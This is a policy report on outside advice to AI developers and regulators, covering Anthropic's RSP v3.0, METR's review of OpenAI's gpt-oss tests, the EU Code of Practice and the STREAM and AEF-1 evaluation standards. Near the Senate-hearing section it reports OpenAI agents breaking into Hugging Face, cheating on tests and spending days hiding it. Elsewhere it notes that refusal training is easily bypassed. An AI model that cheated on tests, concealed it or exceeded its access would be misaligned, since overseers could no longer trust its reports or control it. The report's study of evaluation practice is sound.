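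*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, sets out Anthropic's two main reasons for changing its policy. The company argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

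Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if competitors did not match it, and now starts from a lower one that it will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

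In return, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, and a risk report every three to six months.

The old pledge always had exceptions. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

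METR had advised developers to include an exception of this kind. In its 2023 proposal, a company could continue if it believed that the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including lobbying intensively for regulation. The company would then have to tell its staff, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Version 3.0 in effect makes METR's exception the normal case. Anthropic can admit in a risk report that the industry's overall risk is too high, but Williams and Freund doubt that this would cause as much alarm as a pause.

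They were critical of the change at first but came to see it more favourably. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk. They thought it was better to drop the pledge and explain why. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without offering anything in return, and that Anthropic still judges itself. The policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report.

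Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but a pledge can be useful even if the company might break it, because breaking it would be public. The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the weakening of its policy. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy, the latest being version 3.4.

The incentive problem is also a fault in METR's original idea. Under an RSP, the company that a pause would hurt decides whether it has reached the point of pausing. METR hoped that outside scrutiny would correct for this, but it could not make developers accept any. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators. METR gave a similar warning in 2023, when it said that voluntary commitments would not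 be enough.

### Templates and shared drafting

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model text for companies that accept the general idea but still have to write a policy. METR wrote it in the voice of an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, and partly on its own comparison of existing policies. METR placed the text in the public domain, so anyone may copy it without asking or giving credit, and outsiders may never learn how many companies have used it.

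Some passages are ready to use, while others have blanks for the developer to fill in. For example, METR proposes running light tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, then leaves a space for the developer to justify that choice. A key in the November 2025 version shows which passages come from the Code, which come from California's frontier AI law (SB 53), and which METR added.

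A model reaches the template's biological threshold if it could significantly improve a non-expert's chances of making or using a weapon able to kill more than 100 people. METR had no agreed test for this, so it relied on earlier decisions by developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each decided, as a precaution, that one of their models might have reached an equivalent threshold. Under the template, a new model that performs about as well as those models on biological benchmarks counts as having reached the threshold, unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study, indicates otherwise.

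This is practical, but it makes the threshold depend on what three companies decided about their own models. It also leaves room for argument. For example, a developer that wanted to avoid the threshold could cite the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, despite its limits.

Before releasing a model that has reached the threshold, the developer would have to check the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced biological capabilities, monitor use and filter the model's answers. It would also have to show that thousands of hours of attempts had failed to find a single technique that defeats the safeguards. METR warns that the safeguards in its examples may not be enough for the risks they are meant to address.

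In August 2025, METR wrote that its template did not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. In November it went further, writing that it did not believe the template was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels, and that it would not recommend it in the absence of legal requirements. The Code requires companies to adopt a state-of-the-art framework, so a company that copied the template unchanged would have a policy that METR believes falls short of that requirement. The template is probably safer to use as a checklist of what to cover than as a source of thresholds.

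Other advisers have drafted text for a particular company. In an August 2025 talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) said that SaferAI, which he founded, had co-written G42's framework. G42 (2025), however, wrote in its press release that METR, SaferAI and other experts had "supported" the work and that their insights helped to shape it. On its website, G42 writes that it built the framework "in collaboration with" METR and SaferAI. None of these accounts makes clear who drafted which parts or what advice G42 turned down.

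The resulting policy has thresholds for biological threats and cyberattacks, four levels of safeguards and four levels of security. For example, it sets a biological threshold at helping someone with only introductory experience of biology, like the amateur in the example, to develop a weapon. G42 also promised internal audits and an annual external review. The framework was still partly a plan when it was published in February 2025. G42 planned to introduce it in phases over more than a year, and expected to spend the first six months setting up the governance and defining the capabilities.

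In METR's comparison, G42's policy has all nine common elements, but it scored at most 34% under SaferAI's criteria, since that was the highest score. SaferAI co-wrote the policy and evidently still did not give its client high marks, although whether an adviser should judge such a policy is a separate question. A policy can therefore fall far short of its co-author's own standard. G42 may have declined some of SaferAI's suggestions, or SaferAI may have thought it unrealistic to ask for more.

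### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

METR's 2025 review for OpenAI is much better documented. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and train it further, and OpenAI cannot withdraw it or add safeguards afterwards. Before the release, OpenAI ran experiments to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make the model.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked three outside parties to examine its method: METR, Daniel Kang, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. METR says its task was to help OpenAI determine whether someone could modify the model to exceed the danger thresholds in the company's safety framework.

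OpenAI required recommendations to concern better elicitation or additional evaluations and to be relevant to catastrophic risk. It also had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. An earlier version of the guidelines had also covered safeguards. METR looked at experiments on biological and chemical weapons and on cybersecurity. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI also did not ask about better-resourced users, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result.

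OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its paper on the method, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The draft's preliminary results and the transcripts came from a different model, o4-mini, which OpenAI had already modified and tested. The reviewers then questioned the researchers in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour. This was a reasonable basis for judging the method, but not how OpenAI carried out the later experiments on gpt-oss.

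METR gave 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group, and marked 6 as highly urgent. The group later concluded that the modified model had not reached the threshold. METR afterwards published its own tally of what OpenAI had implemented (this report adds the totals).

| Kind of recommendation | Urgent ones implemented | All implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
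| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a benchmark in which a model must find mistakes in laboratory procedures, much like the hundred questions in the biological example. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biological evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. METR therefore thought that a model's score on ProtocolQA might determine whether it counted as dangerous.

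It asked OpenAI to check the benchmark more thoroughly. An earlier version had overestimated what models could do, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. The correction would have made the models look less dangerous, so good advice on method doesn't always push a developer towards more caution.

Three other urgent requests were about how OpenAI had produced the scores. METR asked OpenAI to state what resources it assumed a malicious user would have, to separate wrong answers from refusals, and to show how scores changed when a model was given more computation for each task. Another request was about the training data for the experiments, and the sixth was for clear criteria for calling a model dangerous.

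METR reports that OpenAI counted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, although METR's table adds up to 8. Neither organisation explains the difference, but it probably comes from the request for criteria. OpenAI lists clarifying its criteria among the changes it made, whereas METR considers the request only partly addressed and leaves it out of its total.

### The dispute over "High" capability

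OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the label "High" for a level of capability that requires safeguards before release. In biology, a model is at this level if it can meaningfully help people with basic relevant training create known threats. The label matters especially for an open-weight model, because users who download it can train away its refusals.

METR asked which test results would qualify a model for this label, such as which expert baselines it would have to beat, and why OpenAI had chosen them. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, available safeguards and other evidence. It also said it had kept the ProtocolQA benchmark because it measured the ability to detect errors, which the other tests did not.

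METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper. This time OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability. Pre-registering a threshold normally means fixing it before seeing the results. But OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

The two replies do not necessarily contradict each other. OpenAI might use fixed thresholds that its staff then weigh against other evidence, and its framework describes test results as indicative and leaves the final decision to judgment. This approach has some merit, because ProtocolQA had overestimated models' abilities, and a company with an automatic rule might have had to act on a faulty score.

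However, outsiders cannot tell whether a model could cross every threshold and still avoid the label. They also cannot check whether the company changed the thresholds after seeing the results.

METR's task was to judge whether OpenAI's criteria were clear, not whether they were correct. It would prefer developers to publish fixed thresholds rather than revise them for every new model. As a compromise, it suggested that developers could share updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. A company could then replace a faulty benchmark without raising doubts about when it made the change.

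OpenAI had already given METR unpublished details of its training data under a non-disclosure agreement, so a need for secrecy does not by itself explain why it withheld the thresholds. METR seems to have the better argument on this point.

### What adoption counts leave out

OpenAI's counts are still more informative than G42's general thanks to its advisers because they show that the company considered individual recommendations and made specific changes. OpenAI also explained why it rejected three urgent recommendations from the reviewers as a group. For example, one reviewer wanted it to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because the benchmark covered real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI replied that this would leave a major gap. METR, meanwhile, was asking for more checks on the same benchmark. A developer with several advisers may be unable to follow them all, so an adoption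 rate below 100% is not necessarily a bad sign.

A high rate is not necessarily a good sign either, because the developer decided what the advisers could recommend. A proposal that needed two months of laboratory work or a recommendation not to release the weights would have been out of scope, so neither could have lowered the adoption rate. Even within scope, OpenAI implemented only two of METR's six suggestions for additional evaluations, perhaps because new tests were hard to fit into 14 business days.

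The counts also give every recommendation equal weight. A recommendation for clear "High" criteria, which would help outsiders interpret every later test, counts as much as one for an extra graph. "Implemented" also doesn't always mean that the developer did everything it was asked to do. METR wanted graphs of how scores changed with computing effort for both the biological and the cybersecurity evaluations. It found them for only one evaluation in OpenAI's paper and still counted the request as implemented, while OpenAI wrote that it had added them for both fields.

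OpenAI's and METR's counts of the recommendations do not match. OpenAI counted 22 from its three reviewers, 12 of them urgent, and said that it had acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones. If 17 of the 22 were METR's, the other two reviewers made 5. But METR marked only 6 of its own as urgent, so the other two would have to have made 6 urgent recommendations, more than their total. OpenAI may have combined similar suggestions or rated their urgency differently.

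Above all, the counts do not show whether the advice affected the decision. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" and released it. The reviewers may have improved the evidence for that conclusion, or OpenAI may have reached it just as easily without them. To find out, one would need to know how close the model came to OpenAI's thresholds before and after the changes, and OpenAI did not publish those numbers.

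### What a developer gains from outside advice

Review can help a developer improve its tests. Reviewers found weaknesses in OpenAI's experiments early enough for some of them to be corrected. A developer benefits from this even if nobody outside the company hears about it.

The developer also benefits from telling the public that it took outside advice. OpenAI wrote that it had engaged experts to "independently review and validate" its method. "Review" is accurate, but "validate" suggests approval, and METR had left one of its most important questions open. G42 named its advisers in a press release that presented the company as a leader in AI governance. Readers could easily take such statements to mean that METR or SaferAI considered the company's models safe, but neither organisation could judge that from this work.

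A developer can gain this kind of credibility fairly easily. It can choose the advisers and the questions, reject the inconvenient recommendations and still say truthfully that it took outside advice. If the release later goes badly, it can point to the experts it consulted. Consulting experts is by itself weak evidence of safety, because a careless company would also have reasons to do it. This doesn't mean that OpenAI or G42 sought advice for show.

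The claim is more informative when the company also publishes the recommendations it rejected, which OpenAI partly did. It did not act on 11 recommendations, and its model card covers only the 3 urgent ones. METR's account, which OpenAI had the right to approve, also describes the dispute over criteria, but it appeared on 23 October, eleven weeks after OpenAI had released the model for anyone to download.

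## Advice to governments

Regulators can require every developer to follow advice that a developer could otherwise ignore. OpenAI, for example, ignored about half of METR's recommendations on gpt-oss. But influence on governments is harder to trace, because many people advise them at once and officials don't have to say whose suggestions they took.

### Comments on draft guidance

In a public consultation, an agency publishes a draft and anyone may comment on it. METR lists five such comments to American government bodies between June 2023 and March 2025. In one, from September 2024, it asked for fuller treatment of elicitation and robust safeguards in draft guidance on the risk that people misuse AI models. The draft came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

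The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) appeared four months later. It warns that refusal training is easy to bypass and that few techniques exist for testing safeguards under real conditions. This fits METR's advice, but many researchers already knew that refusal training was weak, so the match doesn't show that METR changed the text.

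Other comments are easier to compare with the second draft. In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the think tank IAPS asked the institute to rearrange its seven objectives to follow a model's lifecycle, from before training to after an incident. The second draft still has seven objectives, but a chart shows where each one belongs in the lifecycle. The Center for AI Policy had also asked for more detail on the lifecycle, and welcomed it in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). Because at least two organisations wanted something similar and got part of it, the change can't be credited to either one alone.

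In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) noted that developers would also need guidance on accidents and on AI systems with unintended aims. The second draft still leaves out accidental harm, but this was not a refusal, since MIRI had asked only for future guidance. Companies also had input through the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum (2024), which commented on the same draft as MIRI.

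In October 2024, METR (2024) commented on another proposal, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which wanted developers of advanced models to report to it. METR advised the bureau to refer to NIST's guidance in its reporting rules. METR had also asked NIST to improve that guidance, and it published both responses. The guidance is voluntary, but a mention in the reporting rules would have given it some force.

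### Paid assistance

The European Commission's AI Office pays for some of its advice. In May 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9 million of technical support in assessing the risks of AI models, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The tender had six lots, including one on loss of control.

Late that year, the Commission awarded METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI contracts related to loss of control. EquiStamp is an American company that tests AI systems for vulnerabilities, and Epoch AI is a non-profit that tracks AI development. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) describes the task as building tools that help officials judge how the risk from powerful models is changing. METR says its contract provides a small part of its income.

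Another group of contractors, led by the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, works on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Over three years, the group will hold workshops with the Office, produce risk models and thresholds, and test frontier models, as FAR.AI (2026) explains in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. FAR.AI's partners are SecureBio, which also reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, and SaferAI, which helped G42 with its framework.

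In the biological example, the developer chose its own threshold of 55. Under this contract, the same organisations that advise developers could help the regulator decide whether 55 is low enough. They are in a much stronger position than someone who submits a comment, because the Office has asked for their answer and is paying for it.

### Advisory posts and testimony

Some experts advise governments while working for them. In Britain, Jade Leung is both chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Outside organisations can also join official bodies, as METR has with a NIST consortium on AI safety and the California Cybersecurity Task Force. Outsiders find this kind of advice hard to track because there is often no draft to compare with a final text.

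Painter testified publicly on 30 September 2026 before the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management, at a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Earlier that month, the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, had written to OpenAI, citing METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, another non-profit. He asked the company 16 questions, including why it had continued its tests after seeing signs of trouble, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

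Painter told the Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, he said, and about 700 took part in the break-in. He also said the agents had cheated on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

He urged the government and the companies to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong. Several senators supported this, but the hearing ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Apollo could gain work from this advice because it carries out evaluations, though the advice may still be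 right.

Congress was relying on facts that outsiders had gathered on terms OpenAI accepted. Their investigation gave Hawley much of what he needed for his questions. But Greg Casar, a member of the House, complained to OpenAI that "hand-picked investigators" had received only six days of supervised access. He also pointed out that they had used AI for their analysis and could not rule out errors in it.

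### The EU Code of Practice

Advisers have the most direct influence when they help write the rules. The European Union's AI Act states developers' duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes them specific. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. More than 1,400 stakeholders gave feedback. One of them, Henry Papadatos, a co-author of SaferAI's risk management framework, describes the Code in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

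The Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company following it complies with the law. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. The safety chapter applies to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, which currently means models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. By default, it names four such risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
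- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation

Developers must also look for risks that are not on this list. They must follow a series of steps for each risk they find, and the Code leaves them much choice at every step. The table draws on Papadatos's article and on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| Step | What the Code asks for | What the developer decides |
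|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | State-of-the-art tests of what the model can do and tends to do, some of them open-ended | Which tests to run |
| Risk modelling | A structured account of the pathways from the model to the harm | How many scenarios to model, and in how much detail |
| Risk estimation | The probability and severity of the harm | Whether to use numbers or words |
| Acceptance | Measurable risk tiers, fixed in advance, with a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and which risks are acceptable |

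The safety margin must allow for weak elicitation, safeguards that users bypass, and abilities that emerge after testing. In the biological example, a developer that considered a score of 55 dangerous might therefore have to act at 50.

The Code involves outsiders at two points. One is the full risk assessment, in which developers must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model as well as running their own tests. A developer can skip the external testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a great deal, because few organisations can do this work.

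After release, developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of their models, including some with minimal safety training. This duty also has an exception for similarly safe models. Developers choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria. They may not take legal action against evaluators who test and publish in good faith.

The Code includes the risk modelling and outside testing that SaferAI had proposed five months earlier. SaferAI also preferred numerical tolerances and wanted regulators to set them, but the Code makes numbers optional and lets developers set the tolerances. The Code had so many contributors that nobody can tell how much of the overlap is due to SaferAI.

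Papadatos also points out that the Code does not cover models that a company trains and uses only internally, which he calls a crucial gap for loss of control. METR had argued in a January 2025 article that models can be dangerous before their public release. The final text therefore falls short of METR's view on loss of control, a risk METR now helps the AI Office assess.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to models and recall them. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Signatories must send the AI Office their full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also send a report on each model before releasing it. The Office can therefore examine the reasoning behind a score as well as the score.

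Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million. Papadatos doubted in 2025 that such fines would deter companies that were already spending far more than they earned.

### How "state of the art" turns a method into a rule

The Code repeatedly calls for "state-of-the-art" work but does not prescribe a particular test. Developers have to decide what the phrase means for their own models, and the AI Office has to decide whether they are right. Both need to consult published research to do this.

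Suppose the developer in the biological example still uses its hundred questions. A non-profit then publishes a test that is much better at predicting how beginners perform in a real laboratory, and the Office's contractors recommend it. The Office asks the developer why it has not used the new test. The developer may have a good reason, perhaps that the test covers too few procedures, but it now has to give one. The Office has come to expect a method that was written outside government and that no legislator has voted on.

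Rules that require state-of-the-art methods, rather than naming specific tests, let developers adopt better methods without an amendment. Tests of AI models go out of date quickly, and a law that named the best benchmark of 2024 would by now let companies comply by running an easy one. Developers can also propose their own methods, so they influence what counts as state of the art along with outside advisers.

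But the phrase only compares a method with the alternatives. Cotra sees no settled methods for loss of control, so the best available test could still be poor, and a developer could pass it with an unsafe model. The Code's safety margins partly guard against this, but somebody has to choose their size without knowing how wrong the test might be.

Apollo researchers Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note that loss of control now appears in the Code, California's SB 53, and a bill that Hawley introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal. As more laws mention the risk, more developers will need a method for assessing it, and only a few organisations have one to offer.

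A small group of advisers could therefore gain a lot of influence over what the law requires in practice. METR declined to call its own template state-of-the-art, but a regulator can't count on every adviser to be so cautious.

### Should governments rely on outside advisers?

The practical case for outside advice is that governments have too few experts and can't train more in time. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Non-profits such as METR at least give regulators a second opinion. A regulator that refused outside help would probably have to accept what developers told it.

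After the Hugging Face break-in, Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, wrote that no American agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, and that everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed a federal body that could demand documents and testimony and call on organisations such as METR. These organisations would provide much of the knowledge the body needed.

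The main worry is that advisers will recommend their own methods. This need not be dishonest, since people usually work on methods they believe in. SaferAI, for instance, argued for risk modelling well before it won a contract to supply the AI Office with risk models. But an official who knows of only one method cannot tell whether a better one exists.

The problem is worse when the same adviser is involved at several stages. The consultancy Technopolis Group helped the AI Office prepare the Code and has since won work on risk models and evaluations for enforcing the AI Act. It presents this as an advantage, and it probably understands the Code better than a newcomer would. But it would also be awkward for the firm to report that a part of the Code it had worked on was impossible to enforce.

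The European work is divided into lots, so each risk could have had its own experts, but some organisations work on more than one lot. EquiStamp works on loss of control and, as a subcontractor, on chemical and biological risks. FAR.AI leads the project on chemical and biological risks and is a subcontractor on manipulation. If these organisations share a blind spot, it may affect several of the Office's methods.

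Developers also have some influence over supposedly independent experts. Hatheway argues that academics depend on corporate partnerships for computing power, and that this affects which questions they ask. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses their models extensively for free. A regulator that hires such experts may be less independent of the industry than it seems.

Governments that depend on a few outside evaluators also take a political risk. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and takes a strong interest in AI risk. If the evaluators a government relies on fall out of favour, it may lose their help or its own credibility.

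On balance, governments are right to take outside advice, since for now they would otherwise have to rely mostly on what developers tell them. But they need enough staff of their own to understand the advice, test it and sometimes reject it.

### Building expertise inside government

The UK AI Security Institute is the leading example of a government assessing AI risks itself. It built its own evaluation software, Inspect, and released it in 2024 for anyone to use. Transformer reports that the institute has almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the American one found.

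This gives the British government a source of evidence that doesn't depend on an outside adviser's preferred method. The institute still needs the developers' cooperation, because it has no direct regulatory powers. It also donates to METR and partners with it, so the two are not fully independent sources of advice.

The American centre has talented staff but less influence. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on alignment at OpenAI. Transformer found that the centre played only a minor part when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, even though it seems to have tested the model days earlier. In April 2026, the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing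 its assessments.

The American centre can evaluate a model but has no power to make anyone act on its findings. The European AI Office can order a recall, though it buys some of the expertise it needs for that decision from outside. More experts would help the Office more than the American centre, unless the government also gave the centre more authority.

Governments can do some testing without anyone's permission. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates on behalf of the U.S. Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that all four refused at first but within 12 hours gave information that could help someone plan an attack. OpenAI replied that the testers had used an older version and that it had since improved its safeguards. Because the results appeared months after the tests, the investigators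 could not show whether the current model's safeguards were better.

In-house teams may still use methods from outside. METR (2026) has released Hawk, its platform for running very large numbers of evaluations, to outside users, including at least one government unit. A government that runs its own tests with outside software controls more of the process than one that buys a finished report, but it still needs people who can tell when the software gives a misleading result.

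## Standards for methodological advice

Officials and managers can rarely repeat the tests they receive advice about, so they have to judge the advice by what the adviser writes down. Advice that proposes a test, reviews one or interprets a score should meet six requirements. Two published standards, STREAM and AEF-1, cover parts of these requirements.

### Six requirements

The test has to measure the ability that the threat model depends on. In the biological example, that is the ability to explain why an experiment failed, rather than textbook knowledge. The adviser should explain which step the test represents and how the two differ. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a fictional developer that calls laboratory troubleshooting a good proxy because its experts consider it a necessary step towards a weapon, but acknowledges that the test questions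 do not specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons. If time is short, evaluators should first work out which results would matter to a decision. France's evaluation institute also recommends this, according to its British counterpart, UK AISI.

The elicitation must be good enough, and the adviser should describe it. Otherwise a low score may only mean that the testers stopped too early. The fictional developer's model scores 47.3% with an ordinary set-up and 52.6% with better scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan and use tools. The score rises to 63.7% when the testers also allow more computation and keep the best of five answers. Only the third result exceeds the threshold of 55 in the biological example. Readers therefore need details of the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts and the limits on computation, rather than just a phrase such as "custom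 fine-tuning".

Testing a model without its safeguards can underestimate its capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored higher with its safeguards than without them in two chemical and biological tests, perhaps because the training that stopped it refusing also made it less capable. Simple faults can also lower a score, so UK AISI's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires evidence that a person or a frontier model can complete at least one of the tasks, and calls for testers to look through the logs for broken tools.

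Advice should include the uncertainty in a result and how far the result depends on the testers' choices. The model in the biological example scored 62 out of 100, but it could easily have scored anywhere from 52 to 72 on a different hundred questions of the same kind. The virologists' average of 55 is also uncertain, plausibly by ten points either way if there were only 15 of them. The developer has therefore not shown that the model is better than virologists, although it may be wise to act as if it were. These margins allow only for luck in the choice of questions and experts. To find out how much a scoring rule matters, the testers have to score the results another way and compare.

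Developers should set their thresholds before they see the results, so that they can't choose thresholds to fit the results. McCaslin and colleagues' fictional developer decides in advance that a score below 60% will be strong evidence that its model lacks expert troubleshooting skills, since the multiple-choice test is much easier than real laboratory work. A higher score will be only weak evidence that the model has those skills, and will lead to more tests. In another example, the developer sends its criteria to the British and American government institutes before testing. OpenAI could have done this with its unpublished thresholds for gpt-oss. A developer can still change its interpretation later if it says so.

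A report should also state what the assessor did not assess, since readers may assume that a risk it doesn't mention is low. For example, if none of the hundred questions included a photograph, the report should mention this, because an amateur would probably want to show the model a picture of his failed experiment.

The last requirement is to separate what the assessor verified from what it took on trust. It might have checked a figure against the developer's logs, or an employee might have told it the figure. A reader who can't tell the difference doesn't know which conclusions depend on the employee being right.

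### STREAM

STREAM is a standard for the reports that developers publish alongside new models. Seven of its eight authors work at METR, SecureBio, GovAI or Stanford, and the other is independent. They consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies. The first version appeared in August 2025 and covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this version is not sufficient for laboratory trials with human participants or for red teaming.

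The standard has 28 criteria, which run from the threat model to the interpretation of the results. A grader gives a full point, half a point or nothing for each. For example, a developer that compares its model with human experts earns half a point for giving their number and qualifications, and the full point for also describing how it recruited them. All of this has to be in the report itself, so that readers don't have to search other papers. Developers also have to state how much time their safety staff had to consider the results before release, and predict how the model might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it.

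Some details of a test could help an attacker. STREAM lets a developer leave these out if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then vouches for them in the report. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, divides information about biological tests into what the public should see, what only trusted experts should see and what should stay private. It supports wider sharing only when there is high confidence that sharing will do no harm. This caution is reasonable, but STREAM's rule is better for readers because somebody outside the company has seen what is missing.

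STREAM's main limitation is that it covers only reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are highly flawed, as long as outsiders have enough information to notice the flaws. For example, a developer has to state whether it set its thresholds before or after testing, so one that set them afterwards could apparently get full marks by admitting it. No criterion requires the developer to list the risks it did not test. And a grader with only the report cannot check whether the developer's statements are true.

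Anyone can grade a published report against STREAM, so the standard can be useful even if developers never sign up to it. But this also makes it hard to tell how many developers follow it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. Those reports came out before STREAM did, so the comparison can show where developers fell short of the standard but not whether they have adopted it since.

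### AEF-1

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, concerns the terms on which outsiders test a model. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, and SecureBio and METR helped to develop it. In September 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that several evaluation organisations had adopted it voluntarily.

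SecureBio is one of them and has explained how it applies the main parts of AEF-1. These cover access and resources, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's freedom to choose its methods and interpret its results, openness about both, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the developer will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It discloses its funding, the settings it used and how much time it had, and it warns readers if its access was insufficient. When it redacts something, it says whether the redaction affects its conclusions.

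SecureBio also follows rules that go beyond AEF-1. It keeps some test questions entirely to itself and compares a model's scores on these with its scores on the other questions. If the model does much better on the others, it may have learned their answers in training. SecureBio also publishes corrections when it finds errors in its reports.

An evaluator that adopts AEF-1 still can't make a developer cooperate. AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four. It disclosed this, so readers can give the result less weight, but the testers still had only a fifth of the time they might have needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power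 and that only a legal mandate for outside evaluations would change this.

Critics also question whether AEF-1 does enough to make evaluators independent. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers.

STREAM and AEF-1 complement each other, though neither covers everything.

| Requirement | STREAM | AEF-1, as SecureBio describes it |
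|---|---|---|
| The test fits the threat model | The developer names the threat model and justifies the test | The evaluator chooses its own methods |
| Elicitation is adequate and described | The developer describes its methods and their limits | The evaluator seeks a version without safeguards and discloses its settings |
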